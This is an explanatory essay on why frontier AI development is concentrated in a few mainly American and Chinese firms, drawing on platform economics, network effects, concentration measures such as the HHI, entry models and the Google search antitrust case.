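# How globalisation, digital platforms and monopoly shape who builds advanced AI

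## Globalisation, platforms, monopoly and frontier AI: the terms and the question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known examples in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. They write, program, answer questions in most academic fields and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models itself. Many thousands of businesses sell products that use AI, but nearly all rent or adapt a model that someone else trained. Between three and a few dozen organisations are frontier developers, depending on how strictly one counts, and almost all are based in the United States or China. Explanations for this concentration usually draw on globalisation, the economics of digital platforms and the forces that push some industries toward monopoly.

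### Who trains frontier AI

On a strict count the list is short. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Relaxing the standard a little makes the list longer. In July 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), found six developers with a model above 50 on its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests: Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), Moonshot AI (57), SpaceXAI (54), Z.ai (51) and Meta (51). In early June there had been two. Google, oddly, was not among the six. By the end of September it was back in the top three, according to Artificial Analysis, and in late October its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. So membership can change within a season. The main developers at or near the frontier in late 2026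 are these:

| Developer | Country | Kind of company |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | United States (DeepMind began in Britain) | Division of a platform company, Alphabet |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | United States | Division of a platform company, Meta |
| OpenAI | United States | Independent developer; investors include Microsoft |
| Anthropic | United States | Independent developer; investors include Amazon and Google |
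| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States | Division of SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu | China | Platform companies |
| Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax | China | Start-ups |

A platform company's AI division differs from an independent developer mainly in who owns the machines. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated how much compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run models) the five American developers had at the end of 2025. OpenAI probably came first, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and SpaceXAI fifth, with about 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which hire out capacity in their own data centres. Google DeepMind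 and Meta's laboratory belong to parent companies with huge numbers of chips, but have to share them with other parts of the business. OpenAI and Anthropic are only relatively independent, since their cloud providers are also shareholders and one of them, Google, is a direct competitor. SpaceXAI fits neither category. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and its parent now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

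The Chinese developers have more varied origins. Gul notes that nearly every notable American model came from a venture-backed company or a technology giant, whereas DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and Meituan, which released a strong model in June 2026, is a food delivery company. Sources disagree about whether these developers are at the frontier or behind it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Chinese models had become competitive with American ones on capability and were far cheaper, and that at one point that month they held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between models. By November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was warning of a gap of up to nine months, which it blamed on American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the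 practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

OpenRouter rankings are weak evidence about capability, because a cheap model attracts heavy use whether or not it is the best. Chinese firms look much weaker when measured by revenue. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Most of this evidence is consistent with Chinese firms being some months behind, and Moonshot's third place in July is a sign of how quickly the gap can shrink.

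Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* used Epoch AI's database of notable models and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier training. As of October 2026, the strongest model from any other country was Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral.

### Globalisation, platforms and monopoly

Globalisation here means that national markets join into larger ones, both for selling and for buying. A developer can sell the same model almost everywhere, which is how OpenAI serves around a billion people. It can also buy each input from whichever country makes it best, so a model trained in the United States may run on chips that engineers in California designed and a factory in Taiwan made with Dutch machines. Both buying and selling are still restricted. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to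 China since October 2022, and several leading American models are not on sale in China.

A digital platform is an online service that connects groups of users and sets the terms on which they meet. Google's search engine connects people searching for something with advertisers who want to reach them. Meituan's app connects diners, restaurants and couriers, and OpenRouter is a small platform for AI models. Setting the terms is valuable because it includes deciding who appears first and how much of each sale the service keeps. A platform company is a large firm that makes most of its profit from digital platforms or cloud computing, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba or Tencent. "Big Tech" refers to many of the same companies. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, uses the phrase for firms whose control of several complementary assets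 gives them lasting influence over how AI develops. Marciniak places Nvidia in a distinct but equally strategic position as the leading supplier of chips.

A monopoly, strictly defined, is a market with one seller and no close substitute. The AI supply chain contains at least one: the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Frontier models came closest to monopoly in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had almost no competition. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year. The longest lead since, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Economists usually use "tendency toward monopoly" more loosely, to mean forces that keep reducing the number of firms able to survive in a market. Those forces can stop while three or four firms remain.

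### Size, concentration and market power

People arguing about AI companies often confuse size, concentration and market power. A firm's size can be measured by its sales, staff or stock-market value. A market is concentrated when a few sellers make most of the sales. A firm has market power when it can raise prices or worsen terms without losing most of its customers. The only pharmacy on a small island is tiny but has a lot of market power. Meituan is huge, but as a seller of AI models it is a newcomer with many rivals.

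A market can also have few leading sellers and little market power, at least for a while. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examined the field in November 2024, when four American developers led the rankings. Their models were so similar that users comparing answers would have preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth only about 58 percent of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra likened this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer. Meta was also giving its Llama models away.

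Low prices in those years are weak evidence of lasting competition, because prices would also be low if investors were paying for market share in the hope of market power later. Korinek and Vipra describe companies racing to become the incumbent, and they expect the economics of compute, data and talent to push the market toward fewer developers, even if developers were competing hard at the time.

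Terms can get worse without the price going up. A cloud provider can decide who gets scarce computing capacity, and a model developer can decide which uses of its model to allow or whose account to suspend. Marciniak calls this private governance because the decisions are legally contracts but work much like public rules for the people they affect. Being large is not an offence in itself, but on this account the danger is greatest where people need the service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how the provider decides and have nowhere to appeal.

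### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To calculate it, one takes each firm's percentage share of the market, squares it and adds up the results. For a market in which four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader, with 40 percent of sales, contributes more than half of the total. The index runs from near zero, for a market with very many small sellers, to 10,000 (100²) for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for an index of 3,000. A simple count of firms would miss differences in their market shares. *Antitrust Basics*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute explainer critical of the index, compares two markets with four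 firms each. The index is 2,500 if every firm has a quarter of the sales, but 9,412 if one has 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each.

American agencies use the HHI mainly to screen mergers. They generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800, according to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. Under the department's *Guideline 1*, they treat a rise of more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market as significant and presume that a merger causing it would harm competition unless the firms can show otherwise. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, their joint share of 30 percent would contribute 900 points, compared with 500 from their separate shares. The index would rise by 400 points, from 3,000 to 3,400, which is four times the threshold for the presumption.

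The 1,800 threshold is a convention. It was 2,500 from 2010 until new guidelines lowered it back to 1,800 in December 2023, as Quillian and Nabili (2025) note in *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*. The second Trump administration kept those guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post's *United States market insights*. A market with four equal firms scores exactly 2,500, so the 2023 guidelines made it "highly concentrated" without any change in how its firms behaved.

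A high score does not prove market power either. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the reasons economists have given. Carl Shapiro argued in 2019 that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers from worse ones, so one has to find out why it rose in each market. The score also depends on how one defines the market. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that American product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally. This can happen when a national chain opens in a town and competes with the local shops. The definition matters for AI models too. On Akimitsu's figures, their score is below the 1,800 mark when one counts by firm and far above it when one counts by country.

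A low score can mislead in the other direction. Marciniak points out that a customer may have a dozen models to choose from that all depend on the same cloud provider or chipmaker. Switching models then does not remove that dependence, which can be seen only by examining the whole chain of production.

### From minerals to applications

The AI supply chain starts with minerals such as gallium, a metal that goes into some chips and comes almost entirely from China. Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. These data centres also need large amounts of electricity, and cloud providers rent out much of their capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon,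 Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 percent of global AI compute. Developers use this capacity to train and run models, which reach users through applications such as chatbots, coding assistants and office software. Some of these stages are chokepoints, meaning that so few suppliers control them that buyers have no alternative, and Akimitsu finds the tightest ones among chips and minerals. Some firms also operate at several stages, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains Gemini and uses it in its own products. Anthropic trains models and sells access to them, but rents most of the chips and data centres it needs.

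### Who can build it, and how safely

Observers disagree about who will be able to build frontier AI in the coming years. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis declared that the frontier had "opened up". Two months earlier, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) described the market as consolidating around OpenAI and Anthropic. In its illustration, the two companies start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and would hold about 80 percent within five years if they increased their compute by a third more each year than the world as a whole. That growth rate is an assumption, and the same analysis found that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of global AI compute at the end of 2025. The two views can be reconciled, because test scores show how many developers can reach a given level today, while compute shares bear on who can afford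 to train later models.

The other question is whether having only a few developers would make advanced AI safer. Some argue that it would, because a government can supervise five companies more easily than fifty, and developers with few rivals have less reason to rush. However, Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI comes to match people at any cognitive task, a concentrated market would probably bring "an unprecedented accumulation of power" to whoever controls the systems, in politics as much as in business. They want competition policy to check that power, but they grant that highly capable models that anyone can download could at some point carry safety risks of their own.

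## Why digital platforms tend toward a few dominant firms

Google was one of many search engines when it launched in 1998, and Amazon and Facebook also had rivals when they started. By 2024, according to Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Google dominated search, Amazon dominated online shopping and Meta dominated personal social networks. Korinek and Vipra trace this pattern to economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback loops and user inertia. All four are forms of increasing returns, meaning that the more customers a firm has, the easier it is to win or keep the next one. Only some of these effects are strong in the market for AI models, but they help explain how the companies that now fund and supply AI developers grew so large.

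### Economies of scale and scope

A search engine must pay to index the web before it makes its first sale. Indexing is largely a fixed cost, meaning one that does not grow with the number of users. If the index costs $1 billion a year, that is $100 per user for a firm with 10 million users and $1 per user for a firm with a billion. The larger firm can therefore charge less, or spend more on quality, than a smaller rival with the same technology. Firms can also save money by making several products together, which is called economies of scope. Google, for example, can use the same data centres and advertising system for search, maps and email.

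Economies of scale alone seldom leave a market with one firm. Carmaking, for example, has huge fixed costs and still supports many producers. The number of firms that can survive depends on how large the fixed costs are relative to the market. If customers pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, several firms can survive when each has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, but only two can when each has fixed costs of $4 billion.

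### Network effects and tipping

A network effect is the increase in a service's value to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct in a messaging app, where each new member is another person to write to. On a two-sided platform, it usually runs from one side to the other. On a delivery app, diners want a wide choice of restaurants and restaurants want many diners, but diners do not care how many other diners there are.

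Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro set out much of the theory in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). In their account, people choose a service partly by guessing what others will choose. If everyone expects one service to win, people have good reason to join it, and it does win, even if an equally good rival would have won under different expectations.

A simple model shows how little it can take for one firm to dominate. Services A and B are equally good and free. Each is worth $20 to a user if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer people do, so a service with half the users is worth $10. Users' tastes also range evenly from valuing A at $10 extra to valuing B at $10 extra. Every month, all users look at last month's shares and pick the service worth more to them.

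If A starts with 51 percent of users, its network is worth $10.20 to each user and B's is worth $9.80. A then gets everyone except the people who prefer B by more than 40 cents, which gives it 52 percent. The following month the gap is 80 cents and A gets 54 percent. A's lead keeps doubling, and after six months B has no users. If the network effect is weaker, so that a service with everyone on it is worth $5 instead of $20, the lead halves each month, and even a 60 percent share falls back toward 50 percent.

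| A's share of users (percent) | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong network effect ($20) | 51 | 52 | 54 | 58 | 66 | 82 | 100 |
| Weak network effect ($5) | 60 | 55 | 52.5 | 51.3 | 50.6 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

The first row is an example of market tipping, in which a contested market shifts to one or a few firms once one gains a self-reinforcing lead. In this model, the market tips only when the network effect is strong relative to differences in taste. Brian Arthur added chance to a similar model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Customers with different preferences arrive in random order, and a run of early customers who prefer one technology can make it the permanent winner. The winner may be the technology that would have served people worse in the long run.

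Network effects often stop at a geographic boundary or weaken as the network grows. A passenger in Boston gains nothing from a taxi app's drivers in Beijing, and once the average wait in Boston is three minutes, adding drivers there helps little. A rival with enough drivers in one city can therefore compete there with a much larger company.

### Free services and years of losses

A platform with two sides has to decide how much each side pays. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole showed in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003) that the split matters as well as the total. Suppose a search engine has 100 users and earns $30 a year from advertisers for each of them. If searching is free, it takes in $3,000. If a $5 annual fee drove away 20 users, revenue would fall to $2,800 ($35 from each of the remaining 80). With only $10 of advertising per user, the same fee and the same loss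 of users would raise revenue from $1,000 to $1,200. Platforms therefore tend to charge nothing to people who leave easily and whose presence the other side will pay for.

It is hard for an entrant to beat a price of zero, but it can offer a better product or pay people to join. Platforms often do pay when they expect a market to tip toward one or a few firms. Korinek and Vipra describe how many platform markets went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses, until the losses became unsustainable and one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

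Competition in China's ride-hailing market ended with one dominant firm. Didi Dache, backed by Tencent, and Kuaidi Dache, backed by Alibaba, spent heavily on subsidies for riders and drivers before they merged in 2015. Uber's chief executive said the company was losing $1 billion a year in China, and in 2016 Uber sold its business there to the merged firm, which then had most of the market. Such losses make commercial sense only if the surviving firm can later raise prices and keep new rivals out.

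Most attempts to build a digital platform fail, so Google and Amazon alone are not a representative sample. Stucke and Ezrachi cite a study that counted 209 platforms that died over 20 years. About 85 percent were transaction platforms, which match buyers with sellers, and these lasted 4.6 years on average.

### Data feedback loops

In a data feedback loop, users generate data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, give the example of Google Maps, which predicts traffic better as more drivers use it. This resembles a network effect, except that data from past users can also improve the product, even after they delete the app.

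In Hagiu and Wright's model, two firms compete on price in each period and learn from every customer they serve. Whichever firm wins the first period wins all the later ones, by a growing margin. Customers may see little of the benefit, because as the winner's lead grows, the loser becomes less willing to subsidise them and the winner can raise its price to match the improvement in its product.

However, the firm that starts with more data does not always win customers at the outset. Suppose an incumbent's data add $10 a year to what its product is worth to each customer, and can add no more. An entrant has no data, but after one year of serving everyone its data would add $12. To win customers in the first year, it must sell at $10 below cost. From the second year on, it can earn $2 per customer a year. If investors value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, those later profits are worth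 $18 now and the entrant should go ahead. If they value it at 80 cents, the profits are worth only $8 and the entrant should stay out. The outcome therefore depends on how patient investors are as well as on who has the data.

Hagiu and Wright's shorter article *Data-enabled learning* concludes that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock users in. Someone choosing a map app can try two and keep the one that works better today, without having to think about which one their friends will use, as they would with a messaging app.

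### Inertia and switching costs

Inertia helps a firm keep the people whom the other three forces attract. Some of this inertia comes from real switching costs, such as moving ten years of photographs or, for a seller on a marketplace, starting again with no customer reviews. Paul Klemperer's work in the 1980s showed that these costs lead firms to offer bargains to new customers and charge them more once they find it hard to leave.

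Products that learn about each user create switching costs. Hagiu and Wright give the example of Google's Nest thermostat, which gets better at setting the temperature the longer someone owns it. A rival's device may be just as good but would have to start learning from scratch. If a product learns from each user and from all users together, people have a reason to join the service they expect others to join, because they will be reluctant to leave it later. Hagiu and Wright think Google search benefits from a true network effect of this kind, even though trying Bing is free.

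People also stay with a service that would be easy to leave because it came preinstalled on their device. Both kinds of inertia are weakest in a young market, where most customers have not chosen yet. Inertia protects whichever firm already has the customers, however good its service is, so it cannot explain how that firm got ahead.

### Google search in court

All four forces appear in the antitrust case over Google's search engine. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the American markets for general search and search text advertising. He found that it had done so through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024). The contracts made Google the default search engine, the one people got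 unless they changed a setting. Google paid $26 billion for these defaults, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults (3)* (2024).

The findings of fact in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) show why a default was worth so much. Google handled about nine-tenths of American searches, and roughly half of all searches came through defaults that the contracts covered. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing was the default, Bing had about 80 percent of searches, compared with its usual single-figure share. That gap is hard to explain unless users tend to keep the default, although some Edge users may like Microsoft's products.

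More searches also gave Google more data. It received about nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and it used people's clicks to learn which results were useful. The difference was greatest for unusual searches. Of 3.7 million distinct phrases in one comparison, 93 percent had appeared only on Google and under 5 percent only on Bing. The judge concluded that the contracts had kept rivals from getting the volume of queries they needed to compete. Better results and more users brought in more advertising money, and Google spent part of it on the next round of default contracts.

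Searchers paid Google nothing, so the clearest sign of its market power was in how it treated advertisers. The U.S. Department of Justice's slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote the court's finding that Google had profitably raised text-ad prices "substantially above the competitive level". Advertisers also received less information about the searches that triggered their ads.

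The case is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. If data and network effects had made Google unassailable, it would have had little need to spend $26 billion on making its search engine the default. Google may have feared real competition for those positions and paid to prevent it, or Apple and other partners may have been strong enough to demand a share of its profits. Either way, the contracts contributed to Google's dominance. So did the quality of its search engine, which the judge called the best in the industry.

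Google is appealing against the finding. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argued in October, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government is appealing against the remedies, which stopped short of a breakup, because it considers them too weak. Both sides have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports.

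### Does more data always help the leader?

Sceptics doubt that data protect a leader for long, because extra data usually bring diminishing returns. If a firm estimates the share of people who click on a link, 100 observations give a margin of error of about ten percentage points, 10,000 give about one point, and a million give about a tenth of a point. Few users would notice the last improvement. Rare searches are the main exception, because a small search engine may have no observations of them.

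As Korinek and Vipra report, Gans (2024) showed that learning from data can even favour the firm that is behind, if the returns diminish fast enough. A new customer's data are then more useful to the laggard. Another 10,000 observations cut the margin of error by almost a third for a firm that already has 10,000, but by only half a percent for a firm that has a million. The laggard therefore has more reason to spend money on winning new customers. But the leader may have a hundred times as many customers supplying data each day, which can cancel this advantage.

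Hagiu and Wright reach a more cautious result. In their model, two firms with the same learning curve can differ only in how far along the curve they are and how good their products are without data. Diminishing returns then shrink the leader's advantage but never reverse it. The laggard still needs a better product or a better way of learning, though by a smaller margin.

Other models differ on whether a gap in data grows. In *Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games* (2019), two firms compete to acquire additional data, and the gap between them narrows on average in every equilibrium. In *Competing Bandits* (2020), a small gap can become a large one. Firms in that model have to experiment on their own users to learn what works, and experiments make the service worse for a while. A firm with little data loses users during this period, so it collects even less data and may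 never recover. *Competing Bandits* argues that earlier work on diminishing returns missed this effect because it studied each firm's learning in isolation. The effect seems most plausible where users can quickly tell that a service has got worse and the firm cannot buy data elsewhere.

Gans considers it decisive whether firms can buy data. An advantage in data should be temporary if they can, but it may last if they cannot. Several firms can use the same data set at once, so a leader could sell copies and keep using the data itself. But it would lose its lead, which gives it a good reason not to sell.

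Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, argue that regulators have overrated the importance of data in general. They note that a critic in 2013 compared Google's hold on data to Standard Oil's hold on oil, yet the most successful chatbot in 2024 came from OpenAI, which had far less data than the big platforms. OpenAI's success is good evidence that data from one market do not guarantee success in another, but it has little bearing on the claim, which the court accepted, that Google's search data protect its position in search.

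### Using several services at once

Network effects are much weaker when people use more than one service, which economists call multi-homing. In the model above, A had 66 percent of users in the fourth month and B had 34. If half of A's users also joined B, someone on B could reach 67 percent of all users, and A would lose its advantage. Many drivers keep two ride-hailing apps open to reach more passengers, and many people have several messaging apps.

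The effect of multi-homing depends on which side of the market does it. Mark Armstrong's *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006) analyses markets in which one side uses a single platform and the other joins them all. If each diner uses only one delivery app, a restaurant has to be on every app to reach all the diners. Each app then controls access to its own diners and can charge restaurants a high commission, even though it has to compete hard for the diners. Several healthy platforms can therefore compete in a market and still treat one side badly. Exclusive contracts and loyalty discounts discourage multi-homing, and a default setting does too, because it saves people the trouble of looking for a second service.

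### How dominant platforms lose

Dominant platforms sometimes lose their lead. MySpace was the leading social network when News Corp bought its parent company for $580 million in 2005. Facebook overtook it within a few years, and News Corp sold it in 2011 for about $35 million. In China, eBay owned the leading auction site when Alibaba launched Taobao in 2003 and let sellers list goods for free. By the end of 2006, eBay had stopped running its own Chinese site.

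The tipping model can also produce this kind of collapse. Suppose A has every user and a new version of B arrives. If B is worth $9 more than A before counting the network, nobody moves, because A's network is worth $20 and even the users who most prefer B value it at only another $10. If B is worth $12 more, a tenth of users switch in the first month, and A's share then falls from 90 percent to 70, then 30, then zero. A dominant platform can therefore look secure against somewhat better rivals and still lose all its users to one that is slightly better than those. Real users do not all reconsider every month, and inertia would slow the fall and increase how much better B has to be.

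Challengers can also avoid the leader's network instead of trying to match it. A new copy of Facebook would be useless to someone whose friends all used the original. TikTok shows people videos made by strangers, so a new user can enjoy it without knowing anyone there. Stucke and Ezrachi wrote that Meta still dominated personal social networks despite TikTok's rise. But in November 2025 another federal judge, James Boasberg, ruled that the government had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube now competed with it for people's time.

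## How a world market favours the largest firms

Network effects often stop at a city or national border, but a firm can spread a fixed cost over customers anywhere. A bigger market can support more firms, just as a city has more restaurants than a village. But its firms can also afford to spend more on their products, and if they all do, the market may end up with the same number of firms as before, each much larger.

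### How many firms a market can hold

Economists often start from a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, in which each firm decides how much to sell and the price adjusts until buyers take it all. The lecture notes *Static Models of Oligopoly* work out how many firms can survive in a simple version, where all firms are identical and serving one more customer costs them nothing, which is roughly true of software. Let S be the size of the market, F the fixed cost of entering it, n the number of firms, x the amount each firm sells and X the total. The price is 1 − X/S, so it falls as firms sell more, but more slowly in a larger market.

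Each firm earns x(1 − X/S) before paying its fixed cost. It stops expanding when the revenue from selling a little more would only make up for the lower price, which happens when:

1 − X/S − x/S = 0

Because the firms are identical, X equals nx. Each firm therefore sells S/(n + 1) units at a price of 1/(n + 1), and earns S/(n + 1)². New firms keep entering until these earnings only just cover F, which gives the number of firms:

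n = √(S/F) − 1

| Case | Market size (S) | Fixed cost (F) | Firms | Price | Units sold by each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original market | 100 | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Market four times as large | 400 | 1 | 19 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Market and fixed cost four times as large | 400 | 4 | 9 | 0.10 | 40 |

When the market quadruples, the number of firms only about doubles, because the extra rivals halve the price and each firm has to sell twice as much to recover the same fixed cost. If the firms also spend four times as much on improving their products, the number of firms stays at nine, so buyers get better products but no more sellers to choose from.

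Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, shows that in many other models, too, the number of firms rises with market size and falls as fixed costs rise. It also falls when price competition gets fiercer, because thinner margins cover less of the fixed cost. A market can therefore have few firms because they compete hard. In the extreme case, where identical firms would always cut their prices down to cost, a second firm could never recover its fixed cost, so only one would enter.

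A market can have too many firms. When S/F is 64, the formula gives seven firms, but *Static Models of Oligopoly* shows that buyers and sellers together would gain most from three. Each new firm takes much of its business from existing ones and has to pay the fixed cost again. Polo adds that where products differ, buyers also benefit from variety, and free entry may produce too few firms. Neither calculation puts any value on limiting the power of the firms' owners.

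### When competition raises the fixed cost

The entry formula takes the fixed cost as given, so it cannot explain why firms would spend more in a larger market. The economist John Sutton offered an explanation in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs, such as a licence fee, are exogenous, meaning outside the firms' control. Others, such as advertising and research, are endogenous, because firms choose how much to spend on them to win customers from one another. Those customers are worth more in a larger market, so firms spend more to win them, and the cost of competing grows with the market. Sutton concluded that such industries stay concentrated however large the market gets.

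Polo illustrates the theory with a model by Richard Schmalensee in which firms all charge the same price and compete only through advertising, though spending on research could work in the same way. A number, g, measures how strongly customers respond to this spending. If one firm spends twice as much as its only rival, it gets 67 percent of the customers when g is 1 and 80 percent when g is 2.

The table shows what each firm earns and spends when g is 1.25 and no firm can gain by changing its spending. The figures are rounded percentages of the market's total margin, which is what customers pay in total above the cost of serving them.

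| Number of firms | Each firm's margin | Each firm's spending to win customers | Left to cover the cost of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 23.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 17.4 | −0.7 |

With six firms, each would lose money before it had paid to enter. Doubling the market would double every amount in the table, including the loss, so a sixth firm would be unprofitable however large the market grew. In general, as the market grows, the number of firms approaches g/(g − 1), which is five when g is 1.25 and two when g is 2. If g is 1 or less, a big enough market can support any number of firms.

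Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, and others have since applied it elsewhere. Ellickson's *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?* used the locations of stores and warehouses to divide nearly all of the United States into 51 markets. Between four and six firms took most of the sales in each market, regardless of its size. Larger markets had more firms, but the additional ones were a fringe of low-quality stores. If AI followed this pattern, the number of companies training models could keep growing without adding any frontier developers.

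Sutton later extended the theory to research spending in *Technology and Market Structure* (1998). According to *Technological concentrations*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, he used a measure called alpha for how far a firm can benefit from its research. Alpha is high when one technology can serve almost everyone and low when customers need many different technologies, because a breakthrough in one then wins few customers from the others. The reviewer thought Sutton had some trouble matching neat theories to messy evidence.

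A general-purpose AI model seems to belong in the second group, since the same model can write code and answer medical questions. But two facts noted earlier count against a very high value. Users in 2024 only slightly preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth, and cheap Chinese models attract heavy use even when better ones are available. If enough customers will settle for an adequate model, a firm wins fewer of them by outspending its rivals.

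### Selling one product to the whole world

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of AI and automation, includes a simple rule for when a developer should train a new model:

(price − running cost) × total use ≥ training cost

Training a model is profitable if the price minus the running cost per unit of use, multiplied by total use, exceeds the training cost. Total use covers all regions over the model's lifetime, with later use discounted. Suppose training costs $2 billion and each of ten regions would bring in $300 million above running costs. A developer selling in all ten would earn $3 billion before training costs and should go ahead. One that can sell in only five would earn $1.5 billion and should not, even if its engineers are just as good. As training costs rise, access to foreign customers matters more.

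Software companies already depend heavily on customers abroad. In 2023, the 100 largest digital multinationals together made 42 percent of their sales abroad but held only 32 percent of their assets there, according to the *World Investment Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. UNCTAD tracks this gap with a "lightness index", the foreign share of sales divided by the foreign share of assets. The index for digital multinationals rose from 1.37 in 2016 to 1.45 in 2020, while for traditional multinationals it stayed at about 1, according to an article on UNCTAD's figures (TCCIM, 2022).

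The averages hide a large difference between American and Chinese platform companies, which appears when one works out the shares from UNCTAD's figures:

| Company | Sales in 2023 ($ billion) | Foreign share of sales (percent) | Foreign share of assets (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 573 | 27 | 26 |
| Alphabet | 307 | 52 | 26 |
| Microsoft | 212 | 50 | 39 |
| Meta | 135 | 63 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 126 | 10 | 4 |
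| ByteDance | 120 | 33 | not available |
| Tencent | 86 | 9 | 36 |

Alibaba and Tencent became giants while selling mostly in China, so a company can grow that large without the world market if its home market is big enough. This may partly explain why the two countries with the largest digital markets are home to nearly all frontier AI developers.

AI is somewhat harder to sell worldwide than ordinary software, because every answer uses computing time and serving distant customers well can require data centres near them. This favours companies that already have the money and experience to build in many countries, and developers that can rent from them. According to UNCTAD, digital multinationals accounted for almost a third of announced greenfield investment in data centres (new facilities built abroad) between 2020 and 2024.

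### Tax, talent, data work and trade rules

A multinational can also choose where to report its profits. It can transfer its software rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, and its subsidiaries elsewhere then pay royalties to use them. The royalties reduce taxable profit in the countries where the customers live. In 2017 Google moved about €20 billion through a Dutch company to Bermuda this way, according to Dutch company filings. Google later said it would end the arrangement.

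A company with $10 billion of profit keeps $7.5 billion at a tax rate of 25 percent. If it can move that profit to a country with a rate of 5 percent, it keeps $9.5 billion, which leaves it 27 percent more to invest. A purely domestic rival cannot do this, and a loss-making start-up has no profits to move, so the advantage goes mainly to established platform companies. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to tax large multinationals at a minimum of 15 percent, but in June 2025 the G7 governments backed an exemption from the main rules for groups with American parent companies.

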